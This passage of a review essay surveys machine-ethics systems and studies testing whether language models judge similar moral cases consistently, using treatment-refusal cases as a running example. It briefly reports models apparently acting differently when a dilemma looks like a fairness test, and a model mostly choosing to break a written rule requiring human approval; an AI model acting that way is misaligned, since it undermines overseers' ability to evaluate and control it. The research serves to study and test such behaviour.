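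Case 3 depends on the word "impose". A model that treats accepted risks as imposed will override the refusal. Otherwise, the second principle doesn't apply, and neither does the first, because the patient isn't the only one at risk, so the model has no instruction. Adding "without their agreement" to the second principle removes the ambiguity, but to fill the gap the developer also has to rewrite the first principle to cover risks borne only by people who have agreed.

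The new wording again raises the question of whether a lodger who stays after learning of the illness has agreed. If the developer adds a third, sensible-looking principle, "Give more weight to severe and irreversible harms", Case 4 becomes undecided again, because the principles don't specify whether this one applies to harms that people choose for themselves. Longer documents can answer more of these questions, but they also contain more sentences that can conflict, which is the problem McLaren found in engineering codes.

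A chatbot usually decides what to say rather than what the doctors will do. If the patient in Case 2 asks how to leave the hospital without treatment, the model could refuse to help, explain his legal position, or help him and urge him to stay away from his neighbours. "Override the refusal" doesn't correspond exactly to any of these, so two models might agree about the case and still respond differently.

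### Two readings of one rule

The clearest illustration of how one principle can produce different verdicts comes from Delphi's developers, who later added written rules to it. Their 2025 paper calls the result DelphiHYBRID. It uses ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". The system deals with each situation in four steps:

1. It paraphrases the situation and breaks it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
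2. It collects judgments on the whole situation, the parts and the paraphrases. Delphi supplies some of these, and the written rules supply others. To apply the rules, the system uses another model that infers likely facts, for example that the shooting kills the bear.
3. It arranges the judgments in a graph and marks the pairs that conflict. Two judgments may conflict because they concern the same moral idea but differ, because one should follow from the other and doesn't, or because they are fundamentally in tension.
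4. It searches for the final judgment that satisfies as many of the logical constraints as possible.

A programmer has to turn each of Gert's principles into something a computer can apply, and the developers did this in more than one way. They might apply "do not kill" to the whole event, for instance, or to one part of it. In their published example about the bear, one version of the rule against killing returns "negative" and another, based on the same wording, returns "neutral". The system as a whole classifies shooting the bear as neutral, meaning that the person may choose whether to do it.

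Here the designers chose both interpretations and could print them side by side. When a developer uses a principle in training, a model interprets it thousands of times, and nobody reads most of the results. Two developers could start with the same written principle and end up with models that interpret it differently.

Small changes in wording also matter. When Delphi's developers changed "have the right" to "should have the right" in their test of human rights, its disagreement fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. They think Delphi took the first wording as a description of the world, where many poor people can't exercise their rights, and the second as an ideal. That reading is reasonable, but it means that someone drafting a principle can't assume the two wordings are interchangeable.

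The written rules made DelphiHYBRID 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of strongly worded queries that people had sent to the demo, but it was 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because a person can inspect the graph, find the judgment that caused a mistake and change the rule behind it. For the genocide query, the graph shows the negative final answer and the judgments the system set aside to reach it.

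Each graph covers only one situation, however, so it can reveal that Delphi gives different verdicts on two paraphrases of Case 2, but not that its verdicts on Case 1 and Case 2 conflict. Even if a system also compared cases with one another, as GenEth did, somebody would still have to decide which cases belong in the same graph.

Delphi's developers had doubted written rules from the start, partly because they saw no conclusive way to settle conflicts between rules. For example, when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, lying breaks one rule and telling the truth breaks another. The developers also wanted to limit the influence of their own values, which affect any choice of principles. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because choosing Reddit and a pool of crowdworkers who were mostly white and American also involved a moral opinion. Choosing Gert's principles did too,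 but outsiders can at least read those principles and object to them.

### Building a library of decided cases

Feng and colleagues propose supplementing written principles with cases. They mention casuistry and the common law as models and illustrate the proposal with a chatbot that answers legal questions.

They first collect a few real questions, which they call seed cases, from online communities. In one, a person who runs a popular mobile game and sells data about its players asks what legal strategy to adopt.

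Next they ask experts what matters. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts saw the seed cases along with five kinds of response that a chatbot might give:

- a warning that the question violates its policy;
- a refusal, with advice to consult a professional;
- general advice without facts;
- a detailed answer that cites specific laws;
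- a question asking for more information.

The experts discussed which responses would be appropriate and what that depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether any players were children, what data it collected and whether its advertisers collected data too. The paper calls these considerations dimensions, as Ashley and Rissland did in HYPO. The new dimensions come from discussing the case at hand, whereas HYPO's designers had to choose theirs before the program could process a dispute.

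In the third step, a language model writes variations of each seed case along one dimension. A person chooses how many, and a larger number produces finer distinctions. The dimension about advertisers has three variations: the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company.

Finally, members of the public judge which responses are appropriate for each case and improve the cases that are unclear. Each finished entry pairs a case with a judgment about how a chatbot should respond. The model can use these entries as precedents for new questions.

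The third step suits the treatment-refusal cases well. Given Case 1 and asked for three versions that vary along the dimension "who is at risk, and have they agreed?", a competent model would probably produce something like Cases 1, 2 and 3. Varying the severity of the illness would produce Case 4. The method deliberately searches for pairs like Cases 2 and 3, so nobody has to discover by accident that they differ. GenEth's test and Delphi's general accuracy score did not include such a search.

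The method works only if an expert mentions the dimension, and it works better if the variations change nothing else. The published variations change quite a lot else. The original question about the game asks in general what a legal strategy should include, while all three variations ask specifically about privacy, advertising rules and users' consent. If the public wanted a more detailed answer to a variation than to the original, the reason might be the advertisers or the narrower question. A careful editor could easily fix this, and the researchers plan to have people refine the cases.

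A more serious difficulty is that the library may leave out hard cases. According to the paper, a case may make a poor precedent if people have no firm view about the right response. That is sensible for vague cases, but people may also hesitate over a clearly described case because it is hard, and Case 3 is a likely example. If the library leaves it out, the model must answer a question about Case 3 from Cases 1 and 2, where everyone was sure.

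### What a precedent does in the library

A language model that finds Case 1 and Case 2 in the library still has to determine which one Case 3 resembles. The proposal includes no method for doing this and no rule for when a precedent is binding. An entry records how a chatbot should respond, but not necessarily why. In the reason model, by contrast, the reason for overriding the refusal in Case 2 determines which later cases Case 2 controls. Without a recorded reason, a language model might apply Case 2 to Case 3 because both mention an infection, and the fact that distinguishes them might not affect its answer.

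The experts' dimensions could help here. If the entry for Case 2 recorded that the public changed its judgment once the neighbours agreed, a model would have a good reason not to apply Case 2 to Case 3. The workshops and the public's judgments would produce most of that information anyway, so it would be worth storing with the case.

The library also needs a way to handle disagreement. Feng and colleagues want to collect diverse judgments, and they mention tools that record how unsure people are or look for common ground between groups. They were still looking for a way to measure when a case had enough judgments. A majority vote would bring back the problem with the three crowdworkers, although readers of the library could see the majority's three answers side by side and notice that they are inconsistent.

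Feng and colleagues expect that different communities could keep different libraries and that a community could use its library with a new model, because the model doesn't have to be trained on the cases. This would suit a hospital that replaces its software every few years. However, two hospitals could treat the same patient differently, each consistently with its own precedents, and a patient transferred between them might object. Feng and colleagues would probably accept the difference, since they worry that a single set of principles imposes one group's values on everybody.

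The paper describes a process and gives examples of seed cases, responses and variations, but it doesn't measure whether a model with a library agrees with people more often than a model with written principles, or whether its verdicts on similar cases are more consistent. A fair comparison would give both models the same information, because a library of several hundred cases contains far more than a page of rules.

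### Who can find and correct the difference

Suppose a hospital finds that its model respects the refusal in Case 1 but overrides it in Case 3, and the ethics committee thinks the neighbours' agreement should have changed the verdict. The committee's options depend on where the model stores the difference between Case 2 and Case 3.

| Method | Where the difference is stored | Who can inspect it | How to correct it |
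|---|---|---|---|
| Training on verdicts | in the model's connection strengths | nobody directly, though anyone can vary a description and see whether the answer changes | add cases with the right verdict and retrain |
| Principles used in training | partly in the text, partly in connection strengths that reflect how a model interpreted it | anyone can read a published text, but not the interpretation | rewrite the text and retrain |
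| Case library | in the decided cases, and in how the model chooses among them | anyone with access to the library can read the cases | change or add a case |

With a system like Delphi, the committee would have to ask the developer for a new version and then check that retraining hadn't changed the verdict on Case 2. With written principles, it could at least point to a word such as "impose" and propose a better one. Most hospitals can't retrain a model, but they could quickly add the revised principle to the instructions the model reads with each request. The model may still interpret the principle as it learned to before.

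With a library, the committee could add Case 3 that afternoon with the verdict "respect". This is the easiest of the three corrections and leaves the other entries unchanged, but it may not be enough. The model might retrieve Case 2 again if the next patient's description mentions fever, a crowded flat and worried relatives. If the model shows which precedent it followed, the patient or his doctor can see the mistake and reply that everyone in the flat has agreed to the risk. With only the verdict, they would have to reword the question and see what happens, as Delphi's users did.

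## Tests of whether language models judge analogous cases consistently, since 2022

Delphi's users found its contradictions by changing a few words and checking whether the verdict changed. Researchers have turned this into two kinds of experiment. Rewording tests describe the same case in different ways, so the verdict should stay the same. Changed-feature tests alter a fact that may matter, such as who is at risk, so the verdict may have to change. The tests detect different mistakes, and a model can do very well on one and badly on the other.

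### What each kind of test misses

A tester might give two models ten descriptions of Case 1 and ten of Case 2. The first model might always answer "respect", while the second usually accounts for the danger to the neighbours but fails to do so once.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, ten descriptions | respect 10 times | respect 10 times |
| Case 2, ten descriptions | respect 10 times | override 9 times, respect once |
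| Verdicts that changed with the wording | 0 | 1 |
| Verdicts that match the stipulated ones | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The first model scores higher on a rewording test, although it is wrong about every description of Case 2. It would pass any other rewording test too, because its answer never changes.

A changed-feature test has the opposite weakness. A model that changed its verdict whenever the text changed would judge Case 1 and Case 2 differently, as the test requires, but it would also judge a patient called Adam differently from one called Ben. Testers therefore need both kinds of test, preferably on the same cases.

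Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one model can give different verdicts on the same text. A tester has to ask the same question several times to find out how often the verdict changes by chance before measuring the effect of rewording.

Changed-feature tests need a standard for when the verdict should change. We stipulated one for Cases 1 and 2, but most experimenters compare the model's verdicts with those of a group of people. This human baseline shows whether the model responds to a change as people do, which is useful even though people can be wrong.

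### The first tests, 2022 to 2025

Some of the human data came from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), in which Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people when it is all right to cut in line. They recruited 407 participants and kept the data from 301 after attention checks. Each participant read about one of three settings: a deli, a bathroom or airport security. There were 25 scenarios in total.

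A customer who has dropped his spoon can probably get another without waiting in line again. Someone who wants tap water can usually go to the front, but someone who wants a soda can't, even though both might delay the line equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that people start from a rule and make exceptions in two ways. They may compare outcomes, as when someone pushes a stranger out of the path of a train, or they may ask whether the person the rule protects would agree, as when someone takes coffee from a colleague who would expect to do the same another day.

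Participants also answered a question about what would happen if everyone could cut in line for the same reason. That question resembles Hare's test because it concerns whether the person cutting in is claiming a privilege he couldn't grant to others. The coffee example is closer to Case 3, although the colleague's agreement is only a guess, while the people at risk in Case 3 have agreed.

In 2022, Zhijing Jin, Levine and others published MoralExceptQA, which tested language models on exceptions to moral rules. According to *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), the models failed to capture the flexibility of human judgment.

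In an early test of rewording in 2023, Nino Scherrer and others gave 28 models moral dilemmas in several equivalent question formats and measured how consistent their choices were. In 2024 a team led by Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri introduced SaGE, which uses semantic graph entropy to measure how much a model's answers vary across moral questions with the same meaning. The team found that even the leading models of the time gave inconsistent answers.

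Those findings are about old models, and at least one no longer holds. Scherrer's team found that models were often close to undecided on ambiguous dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used dilemmas from the same collection and found that 19 of 22 models usually kept to the moral rule. Newer releases from most providers kept to it more firmly.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes a changed-feature test that used the distinction Blass and Forbus had built into their bomb cases, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Its ten scenarios also varied whether the harm was avoidable and whether it came from an act or an omission. People thought an action less permissible when the harm was an avoidable means to the goal. The ratings of both models tested, GPT-4-0613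 and Claude-2.1, correlated positively with people's ratings. Blass and Forbus's case descriptions listed "means" among the reasons, but these models did not need it listed.

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the models also judged two trolley cases differently, redirecting the trolley with a lever and pushing an unwilling person off a footbridge. This is weaker evidence because philosophers have discussed both cases at length, and the models were probably trained on those discussions.

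### Rewording everyday disputes

The largest of the recent rewording studies uses the Reddit forum that supplied many of Delphi's situations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to judge the versions. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

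| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| nothing (repeated runs) | 4–13% |
| a small detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| the point of view | 24.3% |

Small edits changed about as many verdicts as asking again did. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. One version turned the narrator into "the main person" in a third-person story, and another kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. If the finding carries over to medicine, a model may give different advice to a patient who writes "I am refusing treatment" than to a doctor who writes "my patient is refusing treatment".

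Some of the changes in verdict are small, such as a shift from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault", which both blame the narrator. Changes were most common when the original verdict was that nobody was at fault. Models whose verdicts varied on the original text also tended to change their verdict after rewording.

Another set of edits added a sentence meant to persuade, and some of these sentences contain evidence. If the narrator admits that this isn't the first time he has reacted this way, a reader has some reason to blame him more, so a changed verdict may be sensible. "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" is much weaker evidence, but it is still more than a change of wording. Tests that treat all such additions as noise will penalize a model for responding to evidence.

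Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while keeping the dilemma the same, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Models gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time across different prompts that asked for a fixed verdict. When a prompt with no instructions was included, a model gave the same verdict under all three versions for only 35.7% of the dilemmas.

They conclude that these choices affected verdicts more than anything else they varied. The comparison is not quite fair, though the conclusion may well be true. For this part they used 1,200 texts, split equally among four kinds of verdict, so a quarter came from the least stable group, in which nobody was to blame. They also used another model to sort the answers given without instructions into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 66.1% of it. Some of the disagreement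 between prompts may therefore come from how the answers were interpreted.

### Hiding a person's identity in a puzzle

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) kept the dilemma and the facts about a person fixed but changed how the model learned those facts. They adapted 100 everyday dilemmas and told each model the gender and the racial or religious group of four people. One version used plain labels, such as "woman, Hispanic", and the other gave a logic puzzle from which the model could deduce them.

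They first recorded each model's choice with no identities, then counted how often adding an identity made the model switch away from the option that was better for the person described. This happened 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle than with the label, while switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The result held when they counted only the puzzles a model had solved correctly.

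Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance". They think a label such as "Hispanic woman" makes the dilemma resemble a fairness test, so the model behaves as its safety training taught it to, and that the puzzle removes this cue. The asymmetry supports their explanation, because confusion alone should have increased switches in both directions. But the average result also became less favourable for men and for white people, whom safety training presumably does less to protect. Perhaps solving a puzzle makes a model's judgments a little less favourable to whoever the dilemma is about. A puzzle about something irrelevant, such as what the four people had for lunch, would help distinguish the two explanations.

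The 14 models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and much smaller models. One of the 14, Command R7B, gave too few usable answers to appear in the main results. The shift went the other way in GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 235B.

### A conflict rate of 78%

The highest published figure in this group needs more care. Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios:

- a son or daughter tells a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the shops;
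- a library manager divides money between busy and quiet branches;
- a hospital director chooses between care for dying children and a screening clinic;
- a manager decides whether to dismiss a remorseful employee.

For each scenario they wrote prompts for three ethical stances, which judge actions by duties (deontology), by results (utilitarianism) or by the character of the person acting (virtue ethics). Each stance got three wordings per scenario, making 36 prompts in total. They gave these to three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and collected 108 answers.

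Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated each answer into statements of modal logic, which can express that something is possible, necessary, permitted or required. The researchers then compared the three answers each model had given to the same scenario under the same stance, which makes three pairs. With three models, each scenario and stance has nine pairs. We converted the published rates back into counts:

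| Conflicting pairs out of nine | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother with dementia | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library money | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital budget | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissal | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The 78% figure is the top-left entry, 7 out of 9. Four of the 12 combinations have no conflicts, and across the whole study 19 of 108 pairs conflict, or about 18%. The paper reports averages of 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, but the entries in its tables average 19% and 8%.

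Even the lower figures depend on what counts as the same question. One deontological prompt about the mother describes lying to her as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and the model must judge whether lying is morally correct. Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her, and the model must judge whether telling the truth is morally correct. A model could therefore answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other without contradicting itself. The method compares statements rather than yes-or-no answers, so it needn't count such a pair as a conflict. But the prompts still differ in the action to assess and the argument to answer, not just in wording.

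One of the published examples of a conflict also isn't a contradiction. Llama's first answer about the mother was that the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences. Its second was that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, and on the long-term effects. The researchers translated these roughly as

M ↔ B and M ↔ W,

where M means that the choice is morally correct, B that it rests on motives and consequences, and W that one ought to do the weighing. Together they imply B ↔ W. Nokhiz and colleagues object that B and W don't mean the same thing, and conclude that the answers fail to align completely. But B and W can differ in meaning and still both be true, so nothing here is contradictory. Llama gave two incomplete lists of what matters, as most people would if asked twice. The pair still counts toward the 78%, because the study records a conflict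 in all three of Llama's pairs for this scenario.

GPT-OSS-20B is an even clearer case because all three of its answers defend the comforting lie, yet the study finds conflicts in two of the three pairs. The model would have passed a test that compared only verdicts.

Comparing reasons is a good idea in principle, and the reason model of precedent also relies on it. But under that model, two decisions conflict only when they rank the same reasons in opposite ways, so a difference in emphasis isn't enough. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may lose nuance and that they used few scenarios. They also collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they can't tell how much of the variation would have appeared if they had repeated the same prompts. Their results are a reason to test small models more carefully but provide no estimate for larger ones.

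### Changing the context of a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer ran the most thorough of the recent changed-feature tests. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They changed it in three ways:

- a consequentialist version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes;
- an emotional version adds the hostages' screams on a recording;
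- a relational version makes the hostages "your family".

They started from 680 ambiguous dilemmas and, after filtering and review, kept 302, with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational versions, since not every change suited every dilemma. Each model answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the options in both orders. If p is the share of answers that break the moral rule, the effect of a change is

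shift = p(changed dilemma) − p(original dilemma).

A shift of 0.10 means a model broke the rule ten percentage points more often after the change. Most shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15, and nearly all 22 models broke the rule more often after the change. Models that rarely broke it in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas. Their average shifts were 0.122 for the relational versions, 0.105 for the emotional ones and 0.083 for the consequentialist ones. Most models showed the reverse pattern and shifted most on the consequentialist versions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that shifted more on the emotional and relational ones.

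A model's judgments could also match people's on the original dilemmas without shifting where people's did. The table gives three of the published examples. The correlations compare a model's shifts with people's across the dilemmas, so 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation.

| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Correlation, consequentialist | Correlation, emotional | Correlation, relational |
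|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

With only 20 dilemmas these numbers are imprecise, but they suggest that a model's agreement with people about the originals may not predict how closely its shifts match theirs. OpenHermes, a small and fairly old model, agreed least with people about the originals, yet its shifts for the first two kinds of change were closest to theirs.

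These shifts are not necessarily mistakes. The prospect of further crimes changes what is at stake, and most people would call it relevant. The screams add little, since anyone could have guessed that hostages are frightened. "Your family" is harder to classify. Hare's test allows a person to favour his own family as long as he accepts that strangers may favour theirs, but a doctor would struggle to justify overriding a refusal only when her own family was at risk. Sauter and Schirmer don't claim to know how much sensitivity is desirable.

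They also admit that they had no control with an irrelevant addition, so some of the shift might come from the description being longer or more vivid. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather, would have been enough to check this, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva had already shown how to do it.

The researchers also adjusted how sensitive Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was to each kind of change. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the original and changed dilemmas, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. This increased or reduced the shifts in its answers, but lowered its scores on other benchmarks by one to three percentage points. A hospital could in theory use the technique to stop family ties from affecting a model's answers, but the hospital would still have to decide that those ties are irrelevant.

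Shafiei and colleagues also ran their dilemmas with and without stating the negative consequences of each option. Their figure of 4.4 points comes from the version with consequences and measures the effect of the puzzle. Sauter and Schirmer's shifts are a better measure of the effect of stating consequences.

### What the patient knew

The closest experiment to the treatment-refusal cases concerns patients who may have caused their own illness. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two people who need the same kidney, one with no history of harmful behaviour and one who drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. They tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

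People rated the second patient's responsibility for his behaviour at 4.42 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models rated it at 4.43. But most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly preferred to choose at random and considered it unfair to decide by past behaviour.

Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgment and consequence, but it isn't necessarily an inconsistency. Someone can hold a smoker responsible for smoking and still think that hospitals shouldn't ration care by blame, just as someone can think a refusal foolish and still respect it. The models would be inconsistent only if they drew lots for the smoker but denied the kidney to the drinker, and could not identify a relevant difference between the two cases.

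In another set of scenarios, the patient either knew the risks, could easily have found out, or had no access to the information. The patient's knowledge affected the models' judgments more than people's, and the models held an uninformed patient much less responsible. This result is mildly encouraging for Case 3, because consent requires knowing the risk. However, the patient in these scenarios endangers his own health. He affects the other patient only because kidneys are scarce, and nobody asks the other patient to accept a risk.

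### Preferring to do nothing, and preferring to answer no

Two known biases could produce the right verdicts on the treatment-refusal cases for the wrong reasons. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. A yes–no bias makes the answer depend on whether "yes" means acting or refraining. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), which Sauter and Schirmer cite, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that both biases were stronger in language models than in people.

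Respecting a refusal usually means doing nothing, while overriding it requires somebody to act. A model with a strong omission bias would therefore favor respecting the refusal in Case 1, which is correct, but might also do so in Case 2. A tester who used only Case 1 would mistake this bias for respect for autonomy. She could check for it by adding a case where respecting a competent patient's choice requires action, such as arranging transport so that he can go home to die.

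The yes–no bias is easier to detect. The tester asks "Should the doctors respect his refusal?" and, separately, "Should the doctors override his refusal?" If a model answers "no" to both, its answers contradict each other. Nokhiz and colleagues' opposite prompts could have measured this bias if they had been otherwise identical.

People don't always show such biases. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, whether someone acted or failed to act had no credible effect on people's ratings. The scenarios involved only mild harms, so the result may not apply to a contagious disease.

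### Who picks out the relevant facts

All these tests give the model a short text written to raise a moral question. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, published from 2020 to 2025, and found that nearly all of them did the same. By their count, only one paper, on text adventure games, required a model to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. They compare the usual practice to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

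That is probably an exaggeration, since Case 3 is hard to decide even when all the facts are given. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon made much the same complaint about legal programs that receive a list of factors, and a language model that reads "the neighbours have agreed to the risk" is also receiving something close to a factor. In a real hospital, that information might be one line in a nurse's notes saying that a lodger said he wasn't bothered.

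Of the 69 papers, 28 assessed consistency across similar cases or repeated questions, while 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer more tests of consistency. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so there is often no correct answer to compare with, but a reasonable adviser should at least treat similar situations alike. They also found no paper that checked whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its verdict. For example, a model might cite the neighbours' agreement in Case 3 when its verdict depended on something else in the text.

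### Who bears the risk, and whether they agreed

None of these experiments varies both who bears a risk and whether that person agreed to it. Two searches of one preprint archive found no experiment that does, but one may exist in a medical or psychological journal.

Some studies come close to testing moral consistency across analogous cases. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) varies whether a person, the model itself or another AI system receives the result of a gamble. Claude Opus was most cautious when the recipient was a person, while the choices of several new models did not depend on the recipient. The study measures willingness to take risks, not whether models judge it right to impose them.

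*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) includes scenarios in which a written rule requires the model to wait for approval, but waiting means that an absent person suffers a loss. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which will be too late. Without deliberation, Llama-3.1 put 85% of its probability on breaking the rule. Deliberation moved about seven percentage points to contacting the approver. The absent person is a third party, but no version of the scenarios has him agree to the loss. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* proposes a better version of the old dilemma about stealing a drug, which would vary whether the theft harms other patients. That would test the difference between Case 1 and Case 2 fairly directly, though it wouldn't vary consent either.

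A fuller test could start from the treatment-refusal cases and fill in the missing combinations. There would be six cases, depending on whether the risk falls on the patient alone, on neighbours who haven't agreed to it, or on neighbours who have, and whether the illness could leave the patient with a limp or kill him. The tester would write each case in five ways, ask both whether to respect the refusal and whether to override it, and repeat every question ten times, for 600 answers. Twenty different stories would need 12,000 answers from each model, far fewer than the 129,156 judgments in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study.

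The stories should differ in subject. In one, a man might refuse to let anyone repair a dangerous gas boiler. Depending on the version, the boiler could harm only him, neighbours who don't know about it, or housemates who have agreed to live with it. Some versions should state the agreement plainly, and others should leave the model to infer it from long notes. A few should make the agreement doubtful, for instance because the housemates are behind with their rent. Changing irrelevant details, such as the patient's name or the colour of the boiler, would show how often the verdict changes for no reason.

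Scoring would be simple for the first two cases and harder for the rest. Any pair of verdicts on Cases 3 and 4 is consistent with the stipulated verdicts, so the tester couldn't mark a model wrong for either respecting or overriding the refusal in Case 3. But she could compare its verdicts across stories. If they allow the housemates to accept a risk of gas poisoning but don't allow the neighbours to accept a risk of infection, the model should be able to name a difference, such as that an infection can spread to people outside the house. She could then remove that difference, perhaps by moving the household to an island, and see whether the verdict changes.

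A human baseline would need a different design from Sauter and Schirmer's. Each of their participants saw only one version of a dilemma, so they had no earlier answer to remember, but this design shows only how the group's average changes between versions. A group can look consistent when its members aren't, and the three crowdworkers who judged Case 3 showed that the reverse is possible too. Measuring individual consistency would require showing the same person several versions, with enough other questions in between that they don't simply repeat their earlier answer.

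She would also have to keep some of the stories private. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares quick and extended reasoning in five leading models, warns that later models may have trained on its published scenarios. A model trained on the gas boiler story and an article about it might give six sensible verdicts on that story and still respect the refusal in Case 2.
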